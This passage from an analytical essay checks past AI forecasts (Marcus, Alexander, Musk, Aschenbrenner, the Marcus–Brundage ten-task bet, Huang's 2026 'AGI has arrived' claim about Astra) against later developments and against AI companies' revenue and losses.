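| Before 2030, Marcus admits that a language model is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | True |
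| Before 2030, a language model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Open |
| When most people agree that AGI exists, it descends from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| The same, without a shift to the neurosymbolic additions Marcus recommends | 66% | Open |
| The same, without any other paradigm shift | 40% | Open |

Marcus settled the first when he called GPT-4 a giant leap. It earns Alexander little, because Marcus had also expected GPT-4 to be better.

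The statement about embarrassing errors is closest to the original dispute. GPT-4's success on the old prompts supports Alexander's position, though the silly mistakes that Marcus later got from GPT-4o weaken it. Comparing the models with a ten-year-old, as Alexander suggested, would be a better test than either result.

The last three statements are nested, so subtracting them gives Alexander's probability for each possibility. He gave 10% to AGI that does not descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning and 24% (90 minus 66) to AGI that descends from it but includes neurosymbolic parts that people deliberately add. He gave 26% to some other paradigm shift and the remaining 40% to deep learning with only necessities added, such as sensors and longer context. He therefore thought Marcus's remedy was unlikely but a serious possibility.

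Reasoning models make the 40% harder to judge. Alexander's standard was that the "brain" of the eventual AGI should not differ much more from the AI of 2022 than that AI did from the systems of 2015. This allows for large changes, since the transformer arrived in 2017. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems changed how developers train networks but kept the transformer, so it may meet the standard.

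### Dates for AGI

Musk made the most exact forecast of AGI in this dispute, and it failed. At the end of 2025, the best models still could not learn from one day's work and build on it the next without outside software. He had allowed more time in 2022, when he said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus publicly challenged him to a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), but he did not accept.

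Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explained his reasoning in more detail in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AGI, by which he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher, would arrive by 2027. He estimated that training computation and the efficiency of training methods were each increasing about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold together. He also counted gains from removing handicaps, for instance by letting a model reason at length or use a computer. He argued that if these trends continued, the four years after GPT-4 would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

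Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which does not commit him to a probability, and that deadline is still a year away. He was right that chatbots would turn into agents. He also expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, which they do in mathematics and programming but not in long-term memory.

Company heads have mostly chosen later dates or more cautious wording. According to TechSpot, Altman and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, both predicted AGI by 2030. HotNews.ro's *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2023 that AI would pass tests approximating normal human intelligence within five years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields "could" come as early as 2026 but might take much longer,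 so almost no outcome could prove him wrong.

Forecasting panels have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and subject experts whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a 2026 report, the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress. That panel's median date for AGI, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. Underestimating progress on benchmarks does not prove that the experts' date for AGI is too late.

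### The bet on ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published the terms of their bet on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film well enough to laugh at the right moments and explain the characters' motives
- do much the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
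- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

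Judges whom both men accept will decide the result. They may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, provided that building one would take only modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but not ten separate systems. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that slow progress in robotics would not determine the outcome.

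If Brundage loses he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's. At those odds Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is at least

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+2{,}000} \approx 91\%$$

But both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore a weaker sign of Brundage's confidence than they would be in a cash bet. Forecasters on Metaculus were much less confident in him. In January 2025, 54 of them gave Marcus an 83% chance on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

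Three of the tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Brundage wins the bet only if a system completes at least eight tasks, so the other seven would not be enough. The system would also have to complete at least one of these three, which hardly anyone manages.

On 3 September 2026, the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Three days later he estimated that Astra had succeeded at one or two. The judges have not ruled on any task, so his figure is one party's estimate. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, though the games in that benchmark are simpler than most commercial ones.

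According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), OpenAI used Astra to formalise a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This is some evidence on the proofs task, but one proof is well short of the clarified standard of 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. OpenAI says an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the solution. If independent mathematicians confirm the solution, Brundage will have a strong candidate for the discovery task.

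### "AGI has arrived"

Marcus gave his estimate in reply to Huang, who had announced on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Huang credited Astra, which he said OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, and promised another 400,000 processors. Brockman had said at the launch that he personally thought "we're there", though earlier in the year he had said in an interview quoted by R&D World that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way. Altman had spoken before either of them, saying in late 2025 that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*.

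Neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI. In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already reached AGI, by which he meant creating a billion-dollar company, even a short-lived one. He also put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He did not return to that definition in September, and no one has yet shown that Astra could found such a company. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

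Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Business Today). He called the announcement an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to ask him for a definition, though it does not make him wrong.

Marcus's own standard can also be criticized. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that Marcus used the ten tasks instead of the definition of AGI he had helped to write, and that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The tasks are older than that definition, so he did not invent them for the occasion. The larger problem is that Marcus and Brundage had agreed only that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality, not that AGI requires it. Most educated adults could not do eight of them either. Astra's low count therefore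 neither supports nor refutes Huang's claim.

### Usefulness and money

Also in December 2022, nostalgebraist (2022) predicted in *gpt-4 prediction*, a blog post preserved on Gwern's website, that GPT-4 "won't be very useful" and that for at least a year businesses would use it for the same kinds of work as GPT-3, in similar amounts. The blogger declined to guess which tasks GPT-4 would manage. No earlier GPT could read Morse code, for example, but nostalgebraist thought that correctly guessing whether GPT-4 could do so would show nothing about the model or the forecaster.

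The reason was that nobody knew how to use such models. The post compared OpenAI to a company that sells nuclear fission through a panel with thousands of mysterious knobs and leaves customers to design the reactor. It also proposed OpenAI's revenue as a test. The company expected dramatic growth in 2023 and 2024, and the post said that either this projection or the blogger's prediction would come true, but not both.

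OpenAI had reportedly told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and press reports later put the actual figure at more than three times that. The blogger's prediction about the amount of use was therefore wrong. The blogger did better on the kind of use, since within a year GPT-4 was neither writing good novels nor doing everything a junior programmer does. The explanation was better still, because much of the later progress came from working out how to use language models, by having them reason in writing, giving them tools and building harnesses around them.

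Marcus's financial forecasts began in August 2023 with an essay called "What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?", which raised a possibility but set no date. In the version published by Communications of the ACM, he worried that governments were making policy around something that "may not grow as expected". A year later, in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, he wrote that he now felt the collapse would come "very soon", but it did not come in 2024 or 2025.

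Marcus (2026) admitted on 13 November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, that inflated valuations had lasted "a lot longer than I expected". He thought the end might be near but said he could be wrong again. By his figures, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%.

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value had also fallen, from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, according to Reuters figures carried by Khaleej Times. But even the lower estimate was almost nine times the $170 billion valuation that DonanımHaber gives for September 2025, a year earlier. *Man Building Superintelligence Warns Humanity About Superintelligence*, in the satirical newsletter The Random Archivist, says that in a rebound after Marcus's post, Anthropic went public and briefly reached $2 trillion, and Nvidia gained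 more than $1 trillion in a day. The newsletter's figures are unconfirmed.

Company accounts are better evidence than share prices about whether the business works. Anthropic filed its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives these figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
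|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $41 million | $386 million | $4.59 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Operating loss | $551 million | $2.98 billion | $8.06 billion | $693 million |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $13.44 | $7.72 | $1.76 | $0.04 |

Headlines about the filing gave a much larger loss, $80.7 billion for the half-year. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, not money the company had spent. The charge arose because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible debt and similar agreements worth more.

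Marcus had argued that AI cannot be reliable without world models, and that "without reliability, profits are limited". Profits have been limited so far. He says that Anthropic's only profitable quarter depended on heavy subsidies from Musk, though the published summaries of the accounts do not confirm this. But the growth in revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that unreliable systems have little commercial value. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 within a year. Anthropic also underestimated this growth. In late 2025 it was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026, but its revenue in the first half of that year was equivalent to nearly $33 billion a year.

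OpenAI's finances are less certain, because the available figures are mostly plans and press reports. DonanımHaber reported in November 2025 that OpenAI planned to take in $13 billion that year and expected to burn $115 billion in cash by 2029. If that is right, OpenAI could meet its revenue targets and still prove Marcus right about profits.

The fact that customers pay for AI does not prove that they benefit from it. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) cites, in support of Marcus, a 2025 MIT survey that found no measurable financial return from 95% of companies' generative AI pilots. But many projects show no return in their first months, so these early trials are weaker evidence about established uses such as programming. Marcus's *Let’s be honest, Generative AI isn’t going all that well* (January 2026) also cited the Remote Labor Index as showing that AI could do only about 2.5%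 of jobs. That figure is a share of whole freelance projects, whereas most jobs consist of many tasks, some much easier than those projects.

Halperin looks for broader evidence in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, so it takes higher rates to persuade them. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so investors who believed in growth of 10% a year would push real rates close to 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. In a separate paper, the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases and stayed down for weeks.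 Roytburg reports that Halperin takes this to suggest that the new models disappointed investors. However, yields would also fall if a release frightened people into buying safe assets.
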